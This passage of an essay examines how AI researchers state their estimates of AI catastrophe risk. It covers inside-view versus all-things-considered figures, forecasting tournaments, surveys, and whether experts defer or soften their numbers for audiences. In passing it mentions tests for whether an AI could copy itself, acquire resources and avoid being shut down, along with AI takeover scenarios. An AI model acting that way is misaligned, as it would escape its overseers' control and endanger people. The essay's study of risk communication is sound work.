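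The comparison with the teacher fails in two ways. Her pupils know that she is there to teach them biology, but when an interviewer asks a famous scientist how worried he is about AI, the audience expects his own opinion. He could avoid misleading them by saying that he is describing what other people think. Biologists also agree about evolution, whereas there is no agreed view on AI risk for him to pass on.

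### Four ways of saying it

To compare the cases so far, suppose a researcher's impression is 50%, and her credence after taking account of other people's views is 15%. She might tell a journalist any of these four things.

| Sentence | Is it true? | Is it sincere? | How listeners may mishear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is 15%" | No record can settle it | Yes | As a measurement, or the field's agreed figure |
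| "I think the risk is 15%" | Yes, as a report of her credence | Yes | As a judgement she reached by herself |
| "My own analysis says 50%" | Yes, if she did an analysis | Yes, as a report of her impression | As what she believes all things considered |
| "Experts put it at 15%" | Probably not | Only if she thinks that is the experts' figure | As her own independent view as well |

A researcher who says "The risk is 15%" leaves out whose credence it is. Her sentence has the same form as a report of a measurement, such as Graunt's death rate, so people may object to it as Huang objected to Hinton's number. That objection is fair against a measurement but not against a credence. She is sincere because 15% is the probability she would act on.

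When a researcher says "I think the risk is 15%", she makes it clear that the number is her credence. But *Gradual Lies* treats "I think" as a phrase that weakens an assertion, so a listener may conclude that she is unsure of her 15%, although the percentage already expresses her uncertainty. He may also suppose that she reached the number on her own. If he then asks her colleagues too, he may count their views twice, because the wording doesn't show whether her estimate already takes them into account.

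A researcher who says "My own analysis says 50%" can mislead people even if the statement is true. Similarly, a man who knows his watch is an hour fast misleads a stranger without lying if he says "My watch says four o'clock" and doesn't mention that it is fast. People normally assume that someone who reports the result of her own analysis accepts it, so the word "own" is a weak signal that she doesn't. If the researcher did no analysis, her statement is false. A researcher whose 50% is a hunch, or what Hinton would call a wild guess, should say so.

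"Experts put it at 15%" is probably false, though it sounds like the safest of the four. She reached 15% by combining her own 50% with other people's lower estimates. Under either averaging rule described earlier, the others' combined figure must be below 15% unless she gave her own impression no weight. If she used the median from the 2023 survey, for instance, the experts' figure is 5%.

"Experts put it at 15%" is true or false regardless of what the speaker believes. A researcher who believed 50% could say it, so listeners can't be sure from that sentence what she believes. They will probably assume that she agrees with the experts, because people who quote experts without objecting usually do.

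A researcher often says only "50%" or "15%", without saying whether the number is her inside-view impression or her all-things-considered credence. Either can be honest, depending on what the audience assumes. At a workshop where everyone has just written down an impression, "50%" is a sincere answer and "15%" would mislead her colleagues. On the evening news, "50%" would mislead, because viewers will take the number as what she believes after considering everything she knows.

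A speaker usually knows what kind of audience she is addressing, but she may not know who will hear her answer later. Hinton's answer to METR, for example, soon reached the public. A speaker who expects strangers to hear her estimate has a reason to say whether it is her inside-view impression or her all-things-considered credence, even if everyone in the room already knows.

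## Do experts change their estimates when they learn that others disagree?

A researcher has two different estimates to label only if other people's disagreement has changed her own. In two Forecasting Research Institute studies where people argued at length about AI risk, disagreement changed their estimates very little.

### A tournament meant to change minds

From June to October 2022 the institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chances of disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and an AI catastrophe. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted what other participants would forecast.

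*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report, describes how participants first submitted their own forecasts, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts and debated the questions again, and everyone submitted another individual forecast.

The two sides' estimates of AI risk were still far apart at the end. A catastrophe had to kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a world population below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the results by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a later report from the institute by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median estimates for 2100.

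| Group | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |

The typical AI expert thought extinction about eight times as likely as the typical superforecaster did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group had materially changed the other's estimates in four months of discussion. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

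Participants have since offered some reasons. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that having 59 questions left too little discussion of each. He also found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the usual hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. Another participant recalled that feedback on his notes often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten the question. His dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

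The opening-stage forecasts were not pure inside-view impressions either. The organisers had given everyone background material listing earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them 5%. One participant, who put the chance of AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had taken a well-known estimate of 10% as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go above it. If he was right, some people had deferred before the discussion began, and comparing early and late forecasts would not show this.

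### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people concerned about AI, most of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, fewer than a million people remained or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

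The participants argued on a private forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern and could question AI risk specialists in three seminars. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours, so the design gave the sceptics more opportunity to be persuaded.

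| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but none of the five who explained the change cited the sceptics' disagreement. GPT-4 had come out that March, and three said governments and the public were taking the danger more seriously than they had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for that reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people survive. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

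If we generously assume that the medians moved only because of deference, we can use the pooling formulas applied earlier to Hinton's numbers to calculate how much weight each camp gave the other's starting estimate.

| Change in median | Weight on the other camp, linear | Weight on the other camp, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned, from 25% to 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Sceptics, from 0.10% to 0.12% | 0.08% | 3% |

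If the two camps had treated each other as equals, each would have given the other's estimate 50% weight, and both medians would have ended at about 12.6% under linear pooling or 1.8% under log-odds pooling. Only the concerned camp seems to have moved when the change is measured in percentage points, but in log-odds both camps moved by similar, tiny amounts.

Misunderstanding does not explain the disagreement well. At the end of the project, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each camp's summary of its opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents wrote. The concerned camp listed the difficulty of killing everyone among the sceptics' strongest points, and the sceptics listed the difficulty of making an AI's goals safe among the concerned camp's.

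The participants also did not expect the next few years to settle the disagreement. They had looked for "cruxes", events before 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, the organisation that recorded Hinton's answer, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. So a sceptic at 0.1% can think there is at most a one-in-ten chance that her estimate will ever reach 1%.

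The camps were much closer on the distant future. The concerned participants gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the median date when they expected AI to displace humans as the main force in the world was 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. Their disagreement was therefore partly about when the danger would arrive. A P(doom) with a deadline of 2100 makes that part look like a disagreement about whether the danger exists.

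### Stubbornness, or doubt about the other side

Karger and colleagues find the tournament result puzzling if participants weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when no one can prove them wrong for decades. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the far future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried the other participants were. That mistake would make them defer too little, because a researcher who estimates the risk at 30% and thinks her colleagues estimate it at 20% sees less reason to lower her estimate than if she knew theirs was 3%.

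The other explanation is that people didn't regard their opponents as epistemic peers, in which case theories of disagreement don't imply that they should give both views equal weight. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that the concerned camp spent too much time in silos without ideological diversity. Conversely, McCluskey thought that sceptical superforecasters hadn't looked hard enough at the technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. This gives worried researchers some support, but it doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it.

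Track records are a more neutral test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked forecasts on 38 of the tournament's questions after their answers were known. Superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and participants' accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk. By this measure the two sides were peers, and neither had good reason to ignore the other's estimates.

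The two groups were less evenly matched on the AI questions. On four benchmarks of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters had put the chance of gold-medal performance at the mathematical olympiad at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. This gives an AI expert some reason to trust her own side about the speed of progress. But four benchmarks are a small sample, and being right that AI will improve quickly doesn't make someone right about whether it will kill anyone.

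In the same check, the median of the participants' forecasts beat a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. On those questions, most participants would have done better to adopt the group's figure. This is the tournament's best evidence that forecasters lose accuracy by sticking to their own estimates, but the questions resolved within about three years, and nobody knows whether the result holds for forecasts about 2100.

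Some participants may have been willing to defer, but only to people on their own side. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative questions for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. They thought the most likely reason was that if people whom participants trusted to reason well changed their minds, something surprising must have come to light. This is sensible, but deferring only to one's own side also helps a camp keep its opinion.

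It's hard to choose between these explanations because each participant in the 2023 project gave only one figure for the main question at the start and another at the end. A sceptic who began at 0.1% may have ignored the concerned camp entirely. Or he may have had an impression of 0.01% and raised it years earlier because he knew that serious people were worried. If so, meeting eleven of them would give him little new evidence, and he would be right to keep his estimate at 0.1%. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking participants for both an impression and an all-things-considered credence at the start and at the end.

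### A blogger at 33%

Alexander gave both an inside-view estimate and an all-things-considered one. Before the tournament results came out in July 2023, he put the chance of AI causing extinction at 33%. The tournament's estimates ranged from 0.3% to 5%, and he admitted that the study could have been designed to make him sweat. He usually excused his disagreements with experts by saying that they had bad incentives or didn't understand probability, but neither excuse applied to well-motivated specialists and champion forecasters.

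He set out two theories of how to respond. On the "inside view" theory, he considers the fact that the experts disagree, and if his estimate is still 33%, that is his probability. On the "outside view" theory, he should defer to the experts, just as he wishes people who reject expert opinion on vaccines would. As a compromise, he considered acting on the outside view but keeping his inside-view estimate intact so that other people wouldn't count the same opinions twice.

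He lowered his estimate to 20 to 25%, which he said was as low as he could make himself go. Given the experts' 3%, that change implies he gave the tournament 27% to 43% of the weight under linear pooling, or 14% to 25% under log-odds pooling. McCluskey's account of the discussions held him back. He felt tempted to move when he imagined anonymous experts applying their expertise, but less so when he read arguments he had already rejected many times. He also joked that the superforecasters and the experts had refused to defer to each other, so anyone who trusted their judgement should refuse as well.

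Someone who defers to the participants about AI but not about how to handle disagreement is being selective. But the participants may have had bad reasons for keeping their estimates, and following their example would then repeat the mistake.

Alexander cut his estimate by a quarter to two-fifths. Robins's fell by nearly three-fifths in 2026, and Hinton's by at least that much, if his lower figure is what he believes. All three changed their estimates by a larger proportion than the median concerned participant did in eight weeks of argument. But people who publish two numbers have already decided that other people's opinions should count, so they are a poor guide to what most researchers do. All three also started with high estimates. A researcher whose impression is 1% and whose credence is 5% has less to explain to her audience, and is probably less likely to mention that she has two numbers.

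### What people mean when a survey asks

Most estimates come from surveys, in which people give one number and nobody argues with them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asked respondents what probability they put on AI causing extinction or something as bad. A researcher could honestly answer with either her inside-view impression or her all-things-considered credence. She will give the second if she reads the question literally, but if she has never separated the two, she will probably give whatever her own reasoning suggests, especially as she sees no other estimates when she answers.

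Estimates also varied with the wording of the question, which AI Impacts changed between respondents. The median was 5% with or without a 100-year limit, but 10% when the question described the cause as people being unable to control advanced AI. That is a narrower event than AI causing extinction in any way, so it should be less likely. Measured in odds, this change of wording moved the median more than eight weeks of argument moved either camp in the 2023 project.

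Members of the public are far more suggestible than experts. A reader commenting on the tournament announcement cited a test in which people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than in percentages. An employee of the institute, replying in a personal capacity, thought the tournament's experts and superforecasters were less easily swayed, because most of the experts had settled views and the superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. The commenter agreed, but replied that the effect was so large that even a much weaker version could distort an expert's answer.

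A LessWrong user once asked people whether the P(doom) they usually give is their inside view or the odds at which they would bet. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that he gives his independent impression, and that his all-things-considered belief is pretty similar. Another respondent said it depended on who was asking and why. Much of the time he gives what he called a "signaling answer", which is neither his real estimate nor a bet he could make. He does this partly to impress or persuade, and partly to have an interesting conversation and find out how other people think. The replies came from a handful of volunteers on a forum where the distinction was already familiar, so they can't show how common either habit is among researchers.

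## How can deference be told apart from strategic softening?

Few people admit, as that LessWrong user did, that they state a probability partly to impress or persuade. If a researcher's own reasoning leads her to 50% but she tells a journalist 15%, the journalist can't tell from the number whether she is deferring to others or softening her estimate.

### Muehlhauser's answer to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky says that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Many effective altruists say instead that it is hard to predict whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but that the chance is worryingly high and the world isn't ready. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, understood Yudkowsky to think that people choose this milder message largely because of what they can say "in polite company".

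Muehlhauser replied on the EA Forum, speaking only for himself. He wrote that since 2010 his inside view had been that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill everyone or severely disempower them. His all-things-considered view was more agnostic and had not consistently been above "probably". He thought his difference with Yudkowsky came mainly from disagreement about how confident anyone can reasonably be about a poorly understood future technology, and less from social pressure on what they said.

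If that is right, his milder statements are what he believes. But his account doesn't show how much of the adjustment is deference, because he lists "partial deference" to other people alongside reference classes, which belong in the impression.

Yudkowsky could accept all this and still argue that social pressure lowers people's estimates. People who work with officials learn that confident predictions of doom embarrass their colleagues, and they may gradually come to think such confidence unreasonable. They would believe what they said, so this would not be strategic softening. But their lower credence would be weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is, because they would have drifted towards it whether or not AI was dangerous.

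Muehlhauser also argued that most concrete progress, such as government AI safety institutes and export controls on chips, came from dozens of people working out of public view for years. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that his best guess, though he was not confident, was that these efforts had done more harm than good. He linked this to the work being done in private, where people often could not talk about their real motives. As a result, he thought, the efforts had tied extinction risk to divisive short-term issues and lost ground when the politics changed.

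Whether the policies worked is a separate question from whether the people behind them were candid. But as Habryka's reply illustrates, people can soften their views without stating a number. An official who hears a campaigner warn about bioweapons does not learn how likely the campaigner thinks it is that superintelligence will kill everyone.

### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, made this complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025). He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that he had much bigger worries, such as superintelligence wiping people out, which he thought could begin in as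 little as three years.

In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares gives examples of cowardly statements. One of his examples is saying that a danger deserves attention "even if you think the chance of it happening is very small" when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. He would ask speakers whether they have communicated how dire they think the situation is.

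In Soares's test, "as you perceive it" could mean either the speaker's inside view or their all-things-considered view. If Muehlhauser told a senator that the outcome was highly uncertain, he would fail the test on the first reading and pass on the second. Soares partly avoids this problem by advising people to set aside whether the risk is 25% or more than 90% and say that the race to build superintelligence is reckless, which a researcher can say sincerely at either figure.

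Soares's evidence concerns whether blunt speech works. He had advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, to say plainly that AI could cause extinction. The legislature weakened the bill and the governor vetoed it. One drafter concluded that an even milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians thought big companies were using the bill to shut out competitors, because nobody who expected extinction would ask for annual reports. He concedes that the episode did not favour either view.

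The book gave him somewhat better evidence. He and Yudkowsky asked seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The drafter was impressed by the endorsements but pointed out that the success of bluntness in 2025 doesn't show that it would have worked in 2023.

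None of this shows how many people believe one thing and say another. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, doubted in the comments that disagreement over whether the risk is 25% or 90% makes people speak timidly to officials. Soares answered that most people in his meetings did not say what they thought. Another commenter agreed that very few people consistently do when the stakes feel high. These are conflicting impressions from people who attend such meetings.

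### Coxon and Hubinger

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a former AI company researcher whose resignation prompted the *Newsnight* interview with Hinton, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He added that he heard the same people express fear in private, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

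He made this claim in passing, to rebut the idea that the companies exaggerate the danger as a marketing stunt. Most of the thread, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, is about the race between companies. He called their safety work inadequate but did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the thread he named none of the executives and gave no examples of what they had said.

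Coxon had some basis for reporting this, having worked at OpenAI and Anthropic for about three years, though only four months of that was at Anthropic. He also left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*), so he had little to gain from talking up the company. But an honest person can still misjudge what colleagues believe, and someone who resigns in alarm may well remember the alarmed conversations best.

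Even if Coxon heard the executives correctly, their remarks fit several explanations. An executive who puts the chance of everyone dying at 10% has good reason to be afraid, and can still calmly tell a reporter 10%. People are also most likely to give their impressions in private conversation. Someone who says 40% over lunch and 15% on television may be deferring, as Adam would be if he told a friend that the tree looked like an oak to him and then bet at 0.6. Coxon's testimony is evidence of softening only if the executives would bet at the number they give in private.

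Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, in a post quoted by CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. He was speaking for himself, not for the company, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits ‘We Do Not Yet Have A Plan’*. Both men confirmed the fear, but in the posts these outlets quote, neither said that colleagues hide it from the press.

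Anthropic and OpenAI were not immediately available to comment to CNBC, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*. A Pentagon official called the warning a doom loop, but that is a judgement about the danger and doesn't address Coxon's claim about private conversations. Olson's opinion column *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* has the better counterargument, which is that people have known for years that Anthropic's bosses think AI could annihilate civilisation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". An executive who says that to a news site isn't hiding much, although he described the outcome more vaguely than Hubinger did.

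Hubinger's post was unusually frank, but it doesn't show whether his estimate reflects deference or strategic softening. "More than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%, and he didn't say whether he had already adjusted it for the views of people who disagree.

### Pressure to sound more worried

People also suspected Hubinger of exaggerating. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many saw his post as either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. When a company's staff say its product could end humanity, they are also telling investors that it is extraordinarily powerful.

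A speaker without shares can also have a reason to exaggerate. thebigmuscle, a LessWrong user, imagines someone whose estimate is 10% talking to a friend whose estimate is 1%. If the friend moves part of the way towards the number he hears, the speaker can say 20% and bring him closer to 10%. Another user replied that the friend has the same reason to say 0.1%. Who gains more depends on how the listener combines the two numbers. The table assumes that each person gives the other's stated figure half the weight.

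| Speaker's true credence | Listener's starting credence | Speaker says | Listener ends at, linear | Listener ends at, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% (honest) | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 10% | 1% | 20% | 10.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 1% (honest) | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 1.0% |

If the listener averages probabilities, the worried speaker gets almost the result he wants by doubling his number, while the sceptic gains almost nothing by dividing hers by ten. The sceptic gains more if the listener averages log-odds. Most people who average at all probably average the percentages, so this incentive favours overstatement. It may still be weaker than the fear of looking foolish. The user who raised the symmetry said the pressure at his workplace was to state a lower figure than he believed.

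Social pressure can also push sceptics' stated estimates up. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, the blogger titotal wrote that effective altruists feel massive pressure to take the arguments for AI doom seriously. Someone who secretly thought it all nonsense might diplomatically say that the outcome is hard to predict but the chance is worryingly high. Yudkowsky attributes the same milder message to people being in polite company. Someone who puts the risk at 80% could say it to reassure officials, and someone who puts it at 0.1% could say it to get along with friends, so a listener can't tell from the wording alone which of them is speaking.

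Other commenters thought that both pressures could exist at once, in different settings. One compared this to a minimum wage debate in which most people favour $15, and those who want $0 and those who want $40 both feel pressure to moderate. Another, sceptical-leaning commenter said he had felt no strong pressure and that people had mostly ignored his arguments. But a reader pointed out that his probabilities were fairly close to the median, so he had less to soften.

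### Reticence in climate science

Climate scientists argued about the same pressures decades earlier. In 1989 Stephen Schneider told *Discover* magazine that scientists feel bound to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but also want the public to act, which tempts them to overstate with simple, frightening statements. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist had to find a balance between being effective and being honest. He added that he hoped this meant being both, but critics often left that out when they quoted him.

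James Hansen, then a NASA climate scientist, argued in 2007 that reticence was the bigger problem. A lawyer once asked him to name a glaciologist who shared his view that the sea could rise by more than a metre this century, and he couldn't think of one on the spot. Yet in conversations and emails he had sensed that specialists were deeply worried about the ice sheets. His evidence is much like Coxon's and has the same weakness, which is that outsiders have to trust his reading of what people told him in private.

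In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared published projections with what happened later. They found that scientists had tended to underestimate important changes, including sea-level rise, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". They attributed this to the scientific ideals of restraint and scepticism, which lead people to demand more evidence for an alarming result than for a dull one. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2007 range for sea-level rise left out the possibility that ice flow would speed up, because nobody could model it well.

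A scientist who leaves out whatever she can't model will sincerely arrive at a lower number, without deferring to critics or worrying about an audience. So the climate record can't show softening, because it shows that estimates were too low but not that scientists privately believed higher ones. The errors also weren't all in that direction. The IPCC's 2007 report claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which the panel later withdrew.

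The comparison is weaker still for AI. Climate scientists share physical laws and can check a projection against tide gauge readings, but no similar measurement exists for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters did underestimate AI progress on the mathematical olympiad, which resembles least drama, but people can underestimate how fast AI improves and still correctly estimate, or even overestimate, the chance that it will kill people.

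### Tests an outsider can apply

Outcomes won't reveal in time whether someone is deferring or softening strategically, so an outsider has to look at how she arrives at her number and uses it. Someone who defers sincerely should also move towards people who are more worried than she is. Suppose a researcher's impression is 30%, and she trusts two colleagues as much as herself, one at 2% and one at 70%. Counting both gives her 34% under linear pooling and 21% under log-odds pooling. Counting only the sceptic gives 16% and 9% respectively. If she says 10%, she has either ignored the worried colleague or trusts him much less, and she should be able to give a reason unrelated to her audience, such as his forecasting record. This test works poorly on someone whose impression is 95%, because few people have higher estimates.

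A sincere credence should also be the same in a government office, on a podcast and in a company canteen. Coxon claims that executives fail this test. A fair test has to compare estimates of the same kind, since a person may give an impression to colleagues who want one and a credence to the public. If she tells both groups that a number is what she would bet at, and the numbers differ, she is misleading one of them.

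Strategic softening can also enter through the weights. Because the choice of peers changes the result so much, a researcher could decide what estimate would sound acceptable and then choose peers whose estimates produce it. Drug trial researchers guard against a similar temptation by declaring what they will measure before they see any results. Robins did something close to this when he published his formula, because readers can now check whether he follows it. If the superforecasters' estimate rose from 0.88% to 5%, his should rise from 17.42% to 19.9%.

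Decisions are harder to fake than statements, but most of them fit a wide range of probabilities. Suppose an employer doubles every £1 a worker pays into a pension, and any catastrophe would come before she retires. Ignoring investment growth, the £2 is worth £1.70 to her if the risk is 15% and £1 if it is 50%. She should accept the offer at any risk below 50%, so accepting it doesn't distinguish a belief of 15% from one of 45%, though turning it down would be more informative.

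Daniel Kokotajlo said his expectations about AI were why his family hadn't paid off its student loans and why he had financed a car over as long a period as he could. But few people can make a large bet of this kind. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out that anyone who spends borrowed money no longer has it to repay the loan if the world survives. So not borrowing heavily doesn't show that a researcher's estimate is low. Staying at an AI company doesn't show it either, since Marks says many staff believe that less careful rivals would carry on without them.

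Disclosure is stronger evidence. A person who says "my own reasoning leads to 50%, but I've come down to 15% because of these people" gives listeners a claim they can check. Someone who softens her estimate strategically can't tell her audience why without defeating the purpose. She could pretend to have deferred, though, so disclosure is good evidence only when it includes details such as whose opinions she used and how much weight she gave them.

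Timing is the subtlest sign. In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, explains that a rational person can often predict which way her credence will move. If she is 99% sure who won an election, she expects the newspaper to make her surer. But her credence today must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences she might hold later. Carlsmith applies this rule to people who say they will take AI risk seriously once experts do, and asks how unlikely they thought it was that experts would.

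The same reasoning exposes some softening. Suppose a researcher has an impression of 50% and says that her credence is 15% because her colleagues see little danger. She also thinks there is an 80% chance that within two years they will come round, and that she would then say 30%. Even if her number fell to zero in the other case, her average future credence would be

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 24%.

Her credence can't honestly be 15% now. If she has done the calculation and still says 15%, she is probably waiting to state a higher number until it is respectable.

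However, if a researcher's estimate rises after other people's do, that proves nothing by itself, because deference requires it. If her colleagues had surprised her by becoming worried, she would be right to raise her estimate. Carlsmith also describes innocent cases in which a person can expect to become more worried. In one, someone on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be deadly, so her risk of dying is 8%. A mile on, she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and her estimate should then rise to 10%, not 50%.

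People's estimates can also jump predictably because they failed to imagine a scenario properly. In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the kind of AI that could cause one would arrive at 65%. He soon realised that this implied about a 92% chance of being fine even after such systems arrived, and he didn't expect to feel that safe when he faced one. He more than doubled his estimate. An outsider who saw only the old and new estimates might have suspected that he had softened the first one for strategic reasons, but Carlsmith says he had been wrong.

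### Hinton and Muehlhauser

| Test | Hinton | Muehlhauser |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards more worried people too | Says he counts everyone he knows, but gave only the less worried as his reason | Defers partly to "many others", whom he doesn't name |
| Same answer for every audience | More than 50% and 10 to 20% to METR, only the lower figure in his broadcast interviews | Both views in one public post, neither as a number |
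| Weights fixed in advance | Gave METR no weights | Gave no weights in the post |
| Matches own decisions | Leaving Google and calling for regulation fit either figure | A career in AI policy fits either view |
| Discloses the adjustment | To METR, but not in his 2025 CBS interview | Yes |
| Rises only when respectable | Same range from 2024 to 2026, over a shorter period | Dates his inside view to 2010 |

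The test of moving both ways can't show that Hinton softened his estimate strategically. Pooling the five earlier estimates gives 34% when averaging probabilities and 11% when averaging log-odds. Without Yudkowsky, the most worried of the five, those figures fall to 19% and 3%. Hinton's 10 to 20% therefore fits averaging log-odds across all five estimates and fits equally well averaging probabilities without Yudkowsky.

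Hinton's September 2026 interview suggests a limit to his deference. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Business Insider, he said it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1%. LeCun puts it far below that, as does the typical superforecaster for extinction this century. If Hinton thinks such numbers are foolish, he probably gives little weight to the people who hold them, and the people who brought him down from 50% must mostly have estimates in between. He could still have reached the top of his range, since pooling his own 50% with only Bengio's 20% and the survey's 5% gives 25% or 19%, depending on the pooling method.

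In the same report, Hinton said he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, but now thinks it is perhaps 10 or less. An unchanged 10% is therefore more alarming than it was. If he had been waiting for alarm to become respectable, he might have been expected to raise his figure in September 2026, when millions of people were reading Hubinger's post. Instead, he agreed to 10%, the bottom of his usual range.

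That counts a little against the idea that he adjusts his number to what an audience will accept. So does his telling METR both figures in a recorded session, which would be odd if he were trying to hide the higher one. But he has also described the number as a way to convey that the risk is serious, and his reason for not saying 50% is consistent with either softening or deference. Deference seems somewhat more likely, but that would reverse if he gave a different answer about which number he would act on with nobody to persuade.

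Muehlhauser's case is clearer. He said that his two views differ, what he took into account and why he trusts the milder one more. We can't tell from a forum post whether he tells officials the same thing, and he gave no numbers or weights, so nobody can check the size of his adjustment. But he led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the early 2010s, when people who predicted that superintelligence might kill everyone were likely to lose a respectable audience, so he clearly did not wait for the idea to become acceptable before associating himself with it.

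## Should a researcher state both numbers, or none?

Muehlhauser had a whole post to explain how his two views differ, but a researcher answering a reporter usually gets a sentence or two. She could give only her impression, only her all-things-considered credence, both, a range, or no number.

A researcher who gives a newspaper both figures, with labels, lets each reader use the one he needs. Readers who will combine many estimates need her inside-view impression, while those who will act on her word alone need her all-things-considered credence. Giving one number is simpler but serves only one of these groups. Giving both works only if both reach the reader, which mostly did not happen with Hinton's.

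She can limit the damage from partial quotation by stating her all-things-considered figure first. If she says "I'd put it at 15%, though my own reasoning alone gets me to 50%", an editor who cuts the sentence short still prints the figure she would act on. Hinton gave METR the higher figure first, and *If Anyone Builds It* stops quoting him there. An editor who wants the more alarming figure can still quote it, but he has to cut the words "my own reasoning" to make 50% look like her belief.

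### Formats that keep judgement and consensus apart

Other fields also need to report what individuals think alongside what a group thinks. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a question privately, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. The newer IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts discuss their reasons between two private rounds. An organiser who keeps the answers from both rounds knows what each person thought before and after hearing from the others.

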